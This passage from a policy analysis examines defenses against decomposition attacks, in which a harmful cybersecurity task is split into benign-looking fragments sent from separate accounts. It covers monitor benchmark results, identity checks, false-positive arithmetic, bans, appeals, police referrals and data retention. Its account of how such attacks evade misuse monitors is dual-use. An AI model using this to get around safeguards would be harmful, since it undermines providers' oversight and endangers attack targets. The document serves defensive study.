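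Repeated attempts worsen the trade-off. If the provider blocks 1 percent of matched requests, the arrangement with stable groups stops every attack on the first attempt, but even it lets 37 percent succeed after two attempts.

The provider also can't learn much from its own decisions, because when it blocks a request, it doesn't find out whether the user was honest. The same problem arises when a payment is refused.

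### The test on 91 tasks

The researchers started with about 500 made-up programming tasks in cybersecurity, which they ran only in a closed test environment. They kept a task if two commercial models refused it as a whole, a smaller model with its refusals removed couldn't complete it alone, and the fragments worked when a stronger model answered each one separately. Of 491 tasks, 262 passed. The benchmark includes the 91 tasks for which every fragment had at least ten matched benign requests.

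Language models wrote the benign requests, each of which asks for the same functionality as an attacker's fragment but in a harmless setting. A request counted only if the resulting code passed the same tests as the code from the fragment. The researchers also used 1.5 million ordinary requests, most of them from real ChatGPT conversations, to measure how often a monitor blocked people who wanted something unrelated.

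The researchers compared ten policies: no defense, eight practical monitors, and a privileged monitor given the exact functionality sought in each request. A policy was admissible if it wrongly blocked at most 1 percent of the matched benign requests and at most 0.5 percent of the ordinary ones. The table shows results for 21 tasks they had not used to train or adjust the monitors. It also includes an idealized reference monitor with access to the identity of whoever combines the answers.

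| Policy | Attack success | Matched benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% |
| Best admissible practical monitor | 97.64% | 0.64% |
| Practical monitor with the lowest attack success | 93.88% | 1.42% (over the limit) |
| Exact functionality known, all accounts combined | 0% | 22.34% |
| Exact functionality known, accounts kept separate | 100% | 0% |
| Knows who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

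The best monitor that stayed within the limits kept a summary of related earlier requests and evaluated it together with each new request. Four others stayed within the limits only because they blocked few or none of the matched requests, so they stopped no attacks.

The privileged monitor made no mistakes about what a request was for, but it still had to either combine requests from unrelated users, which blocked 22 percent of the honest ones, or keep accounts separate, which missed every attack that used a new account for each fragment. It blocked some of those honest requests because it had to decide before later requests arrived. A monitor that could see all the requests in advance would have blocked about 17 percent on the same data.

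The practical monitors detected the relevant functionality fairly well. The monitor with the summary distinguished requests for it from ordinary traffic with an AUC of 0.98. But after the researchers removed an introductory passage that appeared only in the matched benign requests, its AUC for distinguishing the attacker's original fragments from those requests was 0.53, little better than chance.

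On 11 families of tasks unlike those used for training, 99 percent of attacks succeeded against the best admissible monitor. Choosing the thresholds with hindsight would have lowered the success rate to 96 percent. Stopping every attack would have required blocking 65 percent of the matched requests.

The results for practical monitors are weaker evidence than the theory. Four of these monitors used a small 2-billion-parameter model that read only the first 400 characters of each request. In the main test, nearly all the benign requests began with introductions so long that the model never reached the question. A stronger model that read each request in full might do better, though it couldn't beat the ideal monitor under the same conditions.

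The researchers also designed the test so that attackers' requests look like honest ones. For each fragment, they rotated which of the equivalent requests counted as the attacker's, so that a monitor couldn't succeed by recognizing how they had written the fragments. That is reasonable for testing the theory, but the experiment therefore can't show whether real attackers write fragments that stand out.

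The paper lists several other limits. The tasks are synthetic and cover only cybersecurity, and the simulated groups of users don't represent any real service. The monitors judged requests without seeing replies or tool activity, although some of the original monitor designs use both. Most of the 21 test tasks were built similarly to the training tasks, so they do little to test the monitors against new kinds of attack.

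### Why the clustering monitors did better

The clustering monitor by Brown and colleagues caught most attacks in their own tests, but a version of it caught none within the allowed limits in the test with matched benign requests. These results are less contradictory than they look.

The tests differ mainly in what the harmless users wanted. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, these users were doing ordinary coding and web browsing, and the monitor had instructions to refuse break-in exercises and allow normal programming and defensive security work. Few, if any, of these users would have needed the same help as the attackers, so the monitor could refuse anything that resembled a break-in without turning many of them away. In the later test, at least ten honest requests were for exactly what each fragment provided.

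The later test was also not a fair comparison of the two designs. Its version of the clustering monitor used the small model with the 400-character limit, and that model gave almost every request the same score once the introductory passage was gone. That version's failure is weak evidence of how the original would have performed with a capable model.

TwinGate, the system by Sun and colleagues, has a similar gap. It blocked very few harmless requests in its own test. In the later test, however, settings that met the limit for matched requests blocked 43 to 63 percent of ordinary traffic.

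No provider seems to have published data on how often honest users ask for the same things as attackers on its service. Public collections of conversations don't settle the question because they don't show which accounts belong together or who combines the answers.

The answer makes a large difference to how expensive a defense appears. If π is the share of honest requests that match a fragment, the share of all honest requests that a monitor blocks is

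π × (share of matched requests blocked) + (1 − π) × (share of other requests blocked).

In one of the paper's simulations, π, the share of honest requests that were matched, was 0.061 percent. The privileged monitor blocked about a quarter of the matched requests and no others, which came to 0.0155 percent of all honest requests, or about 155 per million. If π were 5 percent, the same monitor would block about 13,000 per million.

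Even when the overall false-positive rate is low, a small group can therefore have much of its legitimate work blocked. Nearly all of the 155 blocked requests might come from security testers, in which case a quarter of this work would be blocked. A provider might accept that rate for requests for help with a dangerous pathogen, but not for requests for scripts that thousands of administrators use.

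Brown and colleagues also say that their monitor doesn't solve distributed misuse and works only when attacks leave enough related evidence. Judging by the logs that Cisco Talos recovered, many real attackers probably leave that much, so clustering is useful against them. The limits proved in the later paper apply to attackers who leave nothing to link.

### Identity checks

In a Sybil attack, one person uses many false identities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examined this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers deal directly with each other. It showed that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all participants having equal resources.

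An AI provider is in a better position than a peer-to-peer network because it can act as the central authority for its own accounts, but this only helps if it checks identities. Different email addresses or phone numbers are weak evidence that two accounts belong to different people.

American banks must collect the name, date of birth, address and identification number of every person who opens an account, and verify the person's identity. AI providers had begun similar checks by 2026, but only for some users.

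OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* explains that the company may require a government ID, a selfie or business documents before giving access to certain products and models. Each person can verify only one account or organization. This rule makes the check useful against a Sybil attack, because an attacker can't use the same ID to verify a second account. People who don't pass keep the access they already have.

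Anthropic asks for identity verification in "a few use cases", according to its help page *Identity verification on Claude*. A user may have to show a physical government ID and take a live selfie to reach certain capabilities or as part of a routine check. Organizations also provide a registration number. The page doesn't mention a limit of one account per person.

These checks protect sensitive features, but an attacker may not need them. If all six fragments of a task look like ordinary programming questions, the attacker can send them from six unverified accounts. To link the accounts, the provider would have to verify the identity of everyone who asks for ordinary help, as banks do with their customers. This would considerably reduce users' privacy and exclude honest people who don't have an accepted ID.

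Even universal ID checks would leave gaps, because the person using an account may not be the one who registered it. The stolen API keys that Anthropic investigated belonged to real companies, and the fake Russian research center had real employees.

Companies that resell access raise a similar problem. According to OpenRouter's *User tracking*, the model provider receives all of a developer's requests under one account-level identity unless the developer adds user identifiers, which reach the provider only in scrambled form. Verifying the developer therefore doesn't identify the app's users.

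### Making accounts expensive

A provider can also make new accounts more expensive, for example by requiring a paid subscription or a deposit. This works best against attacks that need thousands of accounts. If each account cost $20, a network of 20,000 would cost $400,000, but six accounts for a task split into six fragments would cost only $120. To make the six-account attack cost $10,000, the provider would have to charge about $1,700 per account, which few honest users would pay.

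Prices also affect attackers unequally. A state intelligence service can afford accounts that a student can't, so Douceur's exception for equal resources rarely applies. A refundable deposit would be fairer to honest users than a fee, because they would get the money back after a period of normal use, but it would still keep out people who can't spare the money.

### Limiting what the answers can do

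A provider that can control what happens with an answer doesn't always need to know who the user is. For example, a thief might ask a coding agent to check stolen login credentials, while 1,999 administrators make the same request. The provider could let the agent test credentials only on systems whose owner has confirmed the work, perhaps by adding a code to the company's website. Only the administrators could get this confirmation, no matter how many accounts the thief had.

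Such a rule would also address Cisco Talos's finding that models often accept a claim of ownership without proof. But the rule works only while the provider controls the action. If the user asks for a program and runs it on their own computer, the provider can't check which systems the program connects to.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* suggests restricted tools, narrower permissions and closed test environments as ways to limit what attackers can combine, but doesn't test them. These measures all make agents less convenient to use and don't help much when the harmful result is knowledge rather than an action.

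The owner of a system under attack may have evidence that the AI provider lacks. If an attacker uses a different AI account for each step of a break-in, the owner's logs may still show all the steps, because they affect the same machines. A report from the owner could then help the provider link the accounts.

### Sharing information between companies

Attackers can also divide a task among several AI companies so that none receives all the fragments. Banks have the same problem with money launderers. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 protects American financial institutions from liability when they share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, provided they register with the Treasury and follow its rules.

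The closest equivalent for AI companies is a voluntary agreement run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement, announced in March 2025, lets companies exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities specific to advanced AI, according to the Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026). This can include information about possible attackers and technical signs of an attack, according to its *FMF Information Sharing*.

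Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three developers also share information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models by distillation.

The legal position of AI companies is less clear than that of banks. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), who directs the Forum, told a House subcommittee that effective sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control law allows. Meserole also asked for clarity about when information companies give the government might become public.

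Sharing information between companies helps most when one of them has already identified an attacker. If Anthropic bans a group of accounts and passes on their payment details or network addresses, OpenAI can search for the same details among its own accounts. But a careful decomposition attack may never make any company suspicious. To find one, the companies would have to pool the requests of users whom nobody suspects, which would intrude on privacy much more. They would also have to link accounts across a larger pool, and because the requests alone don't show who puts the answers together, they would need to share verified identities as well.

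### How long a block matters

A block helps only until the attacker can get the same assistance from an unmonitored model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer seeing the requests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models.

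In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap for slightly older models. The gap was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Open models can already do serious damage. In another test, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

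In cybersecurity, keeping an attacker away from a new capability may give defenders only about six months. Software companies can use that time to find and fix flaws with the same closed model, so the delay may justify wrongly blocking some requests. The delay is less useful to a hospital or water company that can't update its systems within six months.

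## False positives and what follows a flag

Attackers are so rare among AI users that even a fairly accurate monitor flags far more innocent people than attackers. A second review can remove most of these mistakes, but some of the users it confirms as attackers will still be innocent. The provider therefore has to match its response to how sure it is, and give users a way to contest it.

### Ten million users and a hundred attackers

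Suppose a provider has 10 million users, 100 of them attackers. Its monitor performs like the clustering monitor that Brown and colleagues tested, with a recall of 65.8 percent and a false-positive rate of 1.47 percent. Everyone the monitor flags then gets a more careful review, with a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. (The numbers of users and attackers and the rates for the review are illustrative.)

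| | Attackers | Harmless users | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 9,999,900 | |
| After the monitor | 66 | About 147,000 | 0.04% |
| After the second review | 59 | About 147 | 29% |

A user flagged by the monitor is about 45 times as likely to be an attacker as the average user, but that raises the chance only from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,200.

The second review performs this well only if its errors are independent of the monitor's. They probably aren't, because a user whose questions about break-ins look suspicious to the monitor will often look suspicious to a reviewer too. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 5 percent of the innocent users instead of 0.1 percent, about 7,350 of them would remain flagged, and fewer than 1 in 100 confirmed flags would be correct. A review therefore helps most when it uses evidence the monitor didn't have, such as the user's employer or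 explanation.

The example also counts only one conversation per user, because Brown and colleagues measured false positives per conversation. If each user had twenty conversations and the errors were independent, about a quarter of harmless users, or 2.6 million people, would be wrongly flagged at least once.

Security researchers have known about this problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examines it in programs that detect break-ins on an organization's computers. Its example is a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. For two-thirds of the alarms to be correct, a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless events. With a seemingly low false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the same detector would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2 percent of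 its alarms would be correct.

Axelsson also showed that better recall hardly helps when attacks are this rare, and the same is true for the 10 million users. A monitor that caught all 100 attackers at the same false-positive rate would still flag about 1,470 innocent people for each attacker. At the original recall, half of its flags would be correct only if it flagged about 1 in 150,000 harmless users.

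False alarms can also make people worse at recognizing real ones. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most stop trusting a device if half of its alarms are false. A person reviewing the monitor's flags would dismiss about 2,200 innocent users for each attacker, so a recall of 90 percent may be optimistic. A language model reviewing the flags wouldn't get tired, but its mistakes might be more like the monitor's.

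### False alarms in banking

Banks work with similar numbers when they look for money laundering. In *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, reported that a sample of its members had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 percent of the reports.

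These figures measure precision only roughly. One report may cover several alerts, and investigators can use a report without telling the bank. The trade group also wanted lighter rules, so it had a reason to emphasize wasted effort. Still, most alerts clearly lead nowhere, and banks accept this because an alert by itself doesn't affect the customer.

Declining a card payment affects the customer immediately. Javelin Strategy & Research, a financial research company, estimated in 2015 that about 15 percent of American cardholders had had a payment wrongly declined in the past year. The wrongly declined payments totaled $118 billion, compared with about $9 billion in card fraud. The $118 billion figure overstates the loss, because many customers would have paid another way or tried again.

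Card companies have an easier task than AI providers, because fraud is much more common than AI attacks are likely to be. About 41 percent of the Belgian card model's flags were correct, but that share would fall to about 0.09 percent if only 1 payment in 100,000 were fraudulent.

There seems to be no reliable count of customers whose accounts banks closed by mistake. American law forbids banks to tell customers about suspicious activity reports filed on them, so a customer who loses an account may never learn what caused the suspicion. The best evidence of how much harm false positives can do is the audit of structuring cases, which found that investigators had mostly seized money from legal businesses without first asking the owners about it.

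### Honest users who look like attackers

Some users are more likely than others to be falsely flagged. Security testers are the most obvious example, because they look for the same weaknesses as attackers. Students and testers also learn through the kind of break-in exercises that Brown and colleagues instructed their monitor to refuse. The harmless traffic in that test included few such people, if any, so the false-positive rate of 1.47 percent is weak evidence of how often the monitor would flag security professionals.

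A monitor that compares accounts can also flag one user because of another user's innocent request. While testing their monitor, Brown and colleagues found that ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause many false positives. The final design should reduce this problem, but a user in a specialized field may still be clustered with a few colleagues whose work looks equally suspicious.

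Biologists have a similar problem. A vaccine developer needs to know how a virus infects cells, and so does someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous. Journalists may ask how a scam works or how an extremist group recruits members, often without saying they are writing an article. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that the line between harmless and harmful uses can be subtle. The company says it tries to allow factual, historical and educational questions about violence while leaving out operational details.

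People whose language or work is rare in the training data may also get more false flags. A classifier has fewer examples of what is normal for them, and a behavioral profile has fewer similar users for comparison. An embedding model might group requests partly by language instead of subject, which would put unrelated speakers of a rare language in the same cluster.

No AI provider seems to have published false-positive rates for misuse monitors by language, country or profession, but errors in other text classifiers give reason for concern. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, found that programs for detecting AI-written text wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of essays by non-native speakers, but far fewer essays by American eighth-graders. Misuse monitors detect different things, so the size of the disparity may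 not carry over.

A low average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Suppose 99 percent of harmless users have a false-positive rate of 1.3 percent and the other 1 percent have a rate of 18.3 percent (illustrative figures). The overall rate is still only 1.47 percent. A provider could check for such disparities by writing harmless requests typical of different professions, translating them into many languages and comparing how often its monitor flags the requests for each profession and language.

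### Responses short of a ban

A provider can respond to a flag in many ways, some of which do much more harm than others if the user is innocent.

| Response | Cost to an innocent user | Effect on an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| More logging | Less privacy, usually without the user's knowledge | None until someone uses the records |
| Warning | Worry, and reluctance to ask legitimate questions | May deter a casual attacker, but also reveals the monitoring |
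| Slower service | Lost time | Delays attacks that need many requests |
| Identity check | Personal data, or exclusion for someone without accepted ID | Makes it harder to return with a new account |
| Restricted model | Worse help with sensitive subjects | Removes the most dangerous help |
| Human review | A stranger reads private conversations | May expose the attack, but takes time |
| Suspension | Interrupted work and perhaps lost income | Stops the account |
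| Referral to police | An investigation, or even an arrest | May stop harm outside the provider's service |

These responses don't form a strict order. Many users would rather have a slower service than have a stranger read their conversations, and an identity check that is trivial for one person may be impossible for another.

Some responses to a flag apply only to the current conversation. If a classifier detects a possible attempt to create spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions that change how Claude answers. In a narrow set of cases, the company can stop Claude from answering at all. An innocent user keeps the account but may get a less useful reply and may not find out why.

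OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence. The company may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). For other decisions, OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists past violations among the factors the company considers, along with severity and legal requirements.

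Waiting for repeated signals reduces false positives, but it also gives an attacker more time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* examines this trade-off for break-ins. When hackers are a tiny share of users, acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to both. An AI provider could record a first flag and review the user only after a second, unless the first concerned an immediate danger.

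### Where to set the threshold

Each response needs its own threshold. Let C be the cost of a response to an innocent user and H the harm it prevents if the user is an attacker. The response is worthwhile when the probability p that the user is an attacker satisfies

p > C / (H + C).

A bank can use the same calculation to decide whether to stop a payment. For an AI provider, H should include only the harm that the response prevents. If half of the attackers would succeed anyway with an open-weight model, banning all the attackers prevents only half of the harm.

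Suppose that banning an innocent user costs $500 and that banning an attacker prevents $100,000 of harm on average (illustrative amounts). A ban then makes sense only when the probability that the user is an attacker is above about 0.5 percent. After the monitor's flag, that probability is only 0.04 percent, far too low for a ban. After the second review, it is 29 percent, which justifies a ban even though most of the users banned would be innocent.

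The same amounts can show whether the second review is worth its cost. At $20 per review, reviewing everyone the monitor flags costs about $2.9 million. If the reviews lead the provider to ban 59 attackers, they prevent about $5.9 million of harm. Wrongly banning 147 people adds only about $74,000 in costs.

The calculation becomes much less useful when a few attacks might be catastrophic. If nearly all attacks do little damage but a catastrophic one costs $10 billion, the average harm depends almost entirely on how rare catastrophes are.

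| Chance that an attack is catastrophic | Average harm | Ban when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10,000 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | 0.005% |

With the last estimate, the provider should ban all 147,000 flagged users without a second review, if a ban is its only option. With the first two, it should ban none of them yet. If the chance were 1 in 100, the threshold would fall below the base rate, and under the formula the provider should ban all 10 million users. Too few catastrophes have happened to measure these probabilities, so people who agree about everything the monitor found can still disagree completely about what to do.

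One argument for a low threshold is that a provider can reverse a wrongful ban but not a pandemic, and can't learn the right threshold by trial and error if one error might kill thousands of people. But a low threshold is certain to harm innocent users, and the harm it is meant to prevent may never happen. Some of those users work on vaccines or fix security holes, so banning them could increase the danger the provider wants to reduce.

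The prospect of banning everyone is a good reason to restrict a dangerous capability instead of the users. If a few kinds of help with pathogens account for most of the catastrophic risk, the provider can withhold that help from everyone it hasn't vetted. Most users would never notice, so C would be much smaller than for a ban, although biologists would bear most of it.

A provider can also set a limit on false positives first and then catch as many attackers as possible within it. For example, it might cap wrongful suspensions at 1 in 100,000 harmless users a year overall, and 1 in 1,000 in any profession. Choosing those limits is still a moral judgment, but outsiders can check whether the provider kept to them, whereas they can't check a private estimate of catastrophic harm.

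### Bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many bans it reverses on appeal. The latest figures are in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and earlier ones are in Anthropic (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the company's report for late 2025.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
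| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold from late 2025 to early 2026, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. A larger share of the new bans may have been mistaken, but Anthropic may also have changed how it reviews appeals.

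The figures don't show how often Anthropic bans innocent people. If everyone who didn't appeal in early 2026 deserved the ban, the mistaken bans would be the 42,000 that were overturned, about 0.4 percent of the total. If those people were innocent as often as the people who appealed, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistaken. The true number is probably closer to the lower figure, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But some honest users also give up or open an account elsewhere instead of appealing, and a reviewer may reject a valid appeal.

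Many of the bans are also unrelated to dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service. A useful report would separate these categories and give the results of appeals for each. It would also say how long appeals take, since a security tester who gets an account back after a month may already have lost a client.

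To appeal, a user has to log in with the banned account and fill out a form. Individual customers banned for violating the usage policy can also log in to export their data or delete the account. Being able to recover earlier work makes a mistaken ban less damaging.

At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, including patterns of behavior over time. They can dismiss a flag, escalate it, or decide that the user broke the rules. After a serious violation, OpenAI may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. That makes sense against an attacker, but it makes a mistaken ban more harmful, because the person can't simply open another account.

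OpenAI says it reviews appeals and "may" tell users the reasons for its decisions. A user who doesn't know the reason will find it hard to provide the right evidence, but a detailed explanation could help an attacker avoid the monitor. One compromise is to name the general subject and the dates of the conversations without revealing which signals led to the flag.

OpenAI doesn't seem to publish worldwide totals for bans and appeals comparable to Anthropic's. Its *Trust & transparency* page does give figures for government data requests and child-safety reports.

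Appeals also help a provider improve its monitor, because successful ones are among the most reliable labels it can get for innocent users. But they come only from people who knew how to appeal and could prove their case, so the provider should also review a random sample of uncontested bans.

### Access for vetted professionals

A provider can prevent some false positives by checking professionals before they get flagged. In a trusted-access program, a security tester or biologist gives evidence of who they are and what they work on. The provider then allows requests it would refuse from other users.

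The help articles in Anthropic's *Safeguards* collection cover a Cyber Verification Program with its own security requirements. Anthropic had also planned for exceptions in other fields. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, discusses access for users the company has vetted manually.

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals verify their identity to use the company's models for more sensitive work. OpenAI's *Safety* news page also lists GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity agents, announced on November 5, 2026.

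Vetting could considerably reduce false positives among the users who are hardest for a monitor to distinguish from attackers. Suppose 10,000 of the provider's 10 million users are security testers, and the monitor flags half of them. Vetting four in five testers would prevent about 4,000 false flags. That is a small part of the 147,000 false flags, but these users would probably also have been among the hardest for a reviewer to clear.

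The benefits go mainly to people with an employer or institution that can vouch for them. Independent researchers, students and journalists may do equally legitimate work but lack the right documents. If the provider makes its monitor stricter for everyone outside the program, these people will be worse off than before.

A vetted account is also more valuable to a thief, and a vetted person can still misuse it. The provider should keep monitoring these accounts but look for different things. Malware questions from a vetted malware analyst aren't suspicious, but a sudden change in the analyst's working hours, tools and targets might be. A behavioral profile works fairly well here because the provider can compare new activity with a history of legitimate use.

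### When to alert the police

Providers have debated police referrals mostly in connection with violence. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended a ChatGPT account after detecting activity related to gun violence, but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the account's user killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the community in April for not alerting the police.

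Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in April, and another 30 followed in September. The government of British Columbia also sued OpenAI and Altman, seeking compensation for public spending and a court order requiring the company to improve how it handles conversations that suggest a risk of violence.

The plaintiffs in the September lawsuits claim that OpenAI's safety team recommended calling the police. They allege that the company's global affairs team overruled the recommendation, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The company says the conversations justified a suspension but did not meet its higher internal standard for a police referral.

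It is reasonable to set a higher standard for reporting a user to police than for banning them, because an investigation can do much more harm to an innocent person. That doesn't settle whether OpenAI set the standard at the right level. The lawyer 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* points out that a company's own standard doesn't determine what the law required. Nobody has yet proved in court how specific the conversations were, who decided not to report the user, or whether a report would have prevented the shooting.

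정 also says that a company may face a negligence claim if it doesn't report a user, but may violate privacy law if it hands over conversations without sufficient grounds. A provider that looks for danger might even face more liability than one that never looks, because a court may decide that the provider had taken control of the risk. Such rulings would give companies a reason to monitor less. 정 advises companies to decide in advance who makes these decisions and on what criteria, and to keep records that nobody can change afterward.

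In April 2026, OpenAI said it contacts the police if a user's conversations suggest an "imminent and credible" danger to someone else. A user doesn't have to name the target, method and time for OpenAI to make a referral. Mental health and behavioral experts help assess difficult cases. These flexible criteria should catch some people who reveal only part of a plan, but they also make it easier to mistake someone who is angry or writing fiction for a threat.

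OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no earlier figure and didn't report how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Without those outcomes, nobody outside the company can estimate how many referrals were justified. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing error rates.

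A flag can have serious consequences before anyone has proved guilt, as happened in a case that OpenAI cited as evidence of success. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil, where police arrested a farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may well have protected a child, but investigators need both sides of a conversation to judge what a message meant.

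Decomposition attacks usually provide much weaker grounds for a referral than an explicit threat. In the example with 10 million users, the second review leaves 206 people, about 147 of them innocent. Reporting all 206 would expose more than two innocent people to investigation for every attacker reported. If a provider finds further evidence in one case, such as stolen data or a named victim, it can refer that case without reporting the rest.

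## Privacy costs and ways to reduce them

A monitor that scores users by their history has to store some data on everyone, including the vast majority it never flags. It might store whole conversations or only a single number per user. Storing less exposes users to less harm, but it makes attacks harder to recognize and mistakes harder to correct. In 2026, pressure from business customers led OpenAI and Anthropic to build systems in which software scans the conversations and the customer keeps the records. This keeps the providers' staff from reading the conversations, but it may make it harder to connect the parts of an attack spread across several customers.

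### What the records reveal

| Record | What the provider uses it for | What an outsider could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Any later analysis | Everything the user wrote, including medical, legal and business matters |
| Summaries | Reviewing long histories | The user's projects, problems and interests |
| Embeddings | Finding similar requests | The subject, and often much of the wording |
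| Risk scores | Adding up evidence | Whom the provider suspects |
| Identity links | Grouping accounts | Who uses an account, and which other accounts they have |

Outsiders can get stored text through a data breach or a court order. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a court in The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including those users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data. A judge later ordered the company to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

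Summaries contain less detail than full conversations, but they are easier to search. Someone looking for every user who had asked about bankruptcy or abortion would read a month of summaries much faster.

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text, can reveal nearly as much as the text itself. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), John Morris and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct text from its embedding. The model repeatedly guesses the text, compares the guess's embedding with the original, and corrects the guess. It recovered 92 percent of 32-token passages word for word, and it could recover patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Longer passages were much harder to recover exactly. Adding a little random noise to the embeddings made recovery much less accurate while barely affecting their usefulness for search.

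That attack requires access to the model that made the embeddings. But in 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues, including Morris, showed that a thief who has only the embeddings can extract sensitive information about the documents. A provider that uses a system like TwinGate, which stores two embeddings of every request, should therefore protect the embeddings as carefully as the requests.

A risk score reveals almost nothing about what a user wrote, but a leaked list of high scores could ruin people's reputations. In the earlier example with 10 million users, 71 percent of the people still flagged after a second review were innocent. These innocent users would find it hard to prove their scores wrong if the provider had deleted their conversations.

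Leaked identity records can do the most lasting damage because people can't easily change their name or face. In 2025, the chat platform Discord said that a breach at a company handling its customer support might have exposed the government ID photos of about 70,000 users.

### How much a 30-day window misses

A provider that deletes text after 30 days can compare two fragments only if the user sent them within 30 days of each other. If an attacker sends one fragment every g days and the provider keeps text for W days, the largest number it can ever read together is

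⌊W / g⌋ + 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With W = 30 and a fragment every 12 days, the provider never has more than three of an attack's six fragments. With one every 31 days, it never has more than one.

A provider can keep a user's running risk score after deleting the text, so that earlier fragments still count. The earlier example assumed one attacker per 100,000 honest users, with an attacker 6.8 times as likely as an honest user to send each fragment. Six fragments brought the odds that a user was an attacker to about even, but three raise the probability to only 0.3 percent. A provider that deleted the text but kept the score would still reach about even odds at the sixth fragment.

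But the provider has to calculate that score when each request arrives. If a question from March becomes suspicious only because of another in May, the provider will have deleted the March text by then and can't correct the score, which was calculated as if the first question were harmless.

An attacker who sends six fragments 31 days apart needs about five months, nearly as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity. The attacker would gain little over waiting for a model that nobody monitors, so a 30-day window probably weakens protection less in that field than one would estimate from the arithmetic alone. It could weaken protection more in fields where open models are further behind.

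Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how detection changes with the length of user history a monitor uses. A provider could measure this by running its monitor on the same known attacks with one, seven, 30 and 90 days of history. If the monitor caught nearly as many attacks with seven days as with 30, the provider would have little reason to keep the additional 23 days of data.

### The dispute over Anthropic's 30 days

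Anthropic was considering longer retention before its strongest models came out. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it finished an internal report by April 2026 on how changing its retention policies could improve its safeguards. The 30-day rule took effect on June 9.

The rule affected businesses that had negotiated zero data retention. It changed nothing for individual subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Anthropic promised these businesses that no employee could read retained conversations by default. If an automated system flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could look at it, and a tamper-proof log would record each time they did.

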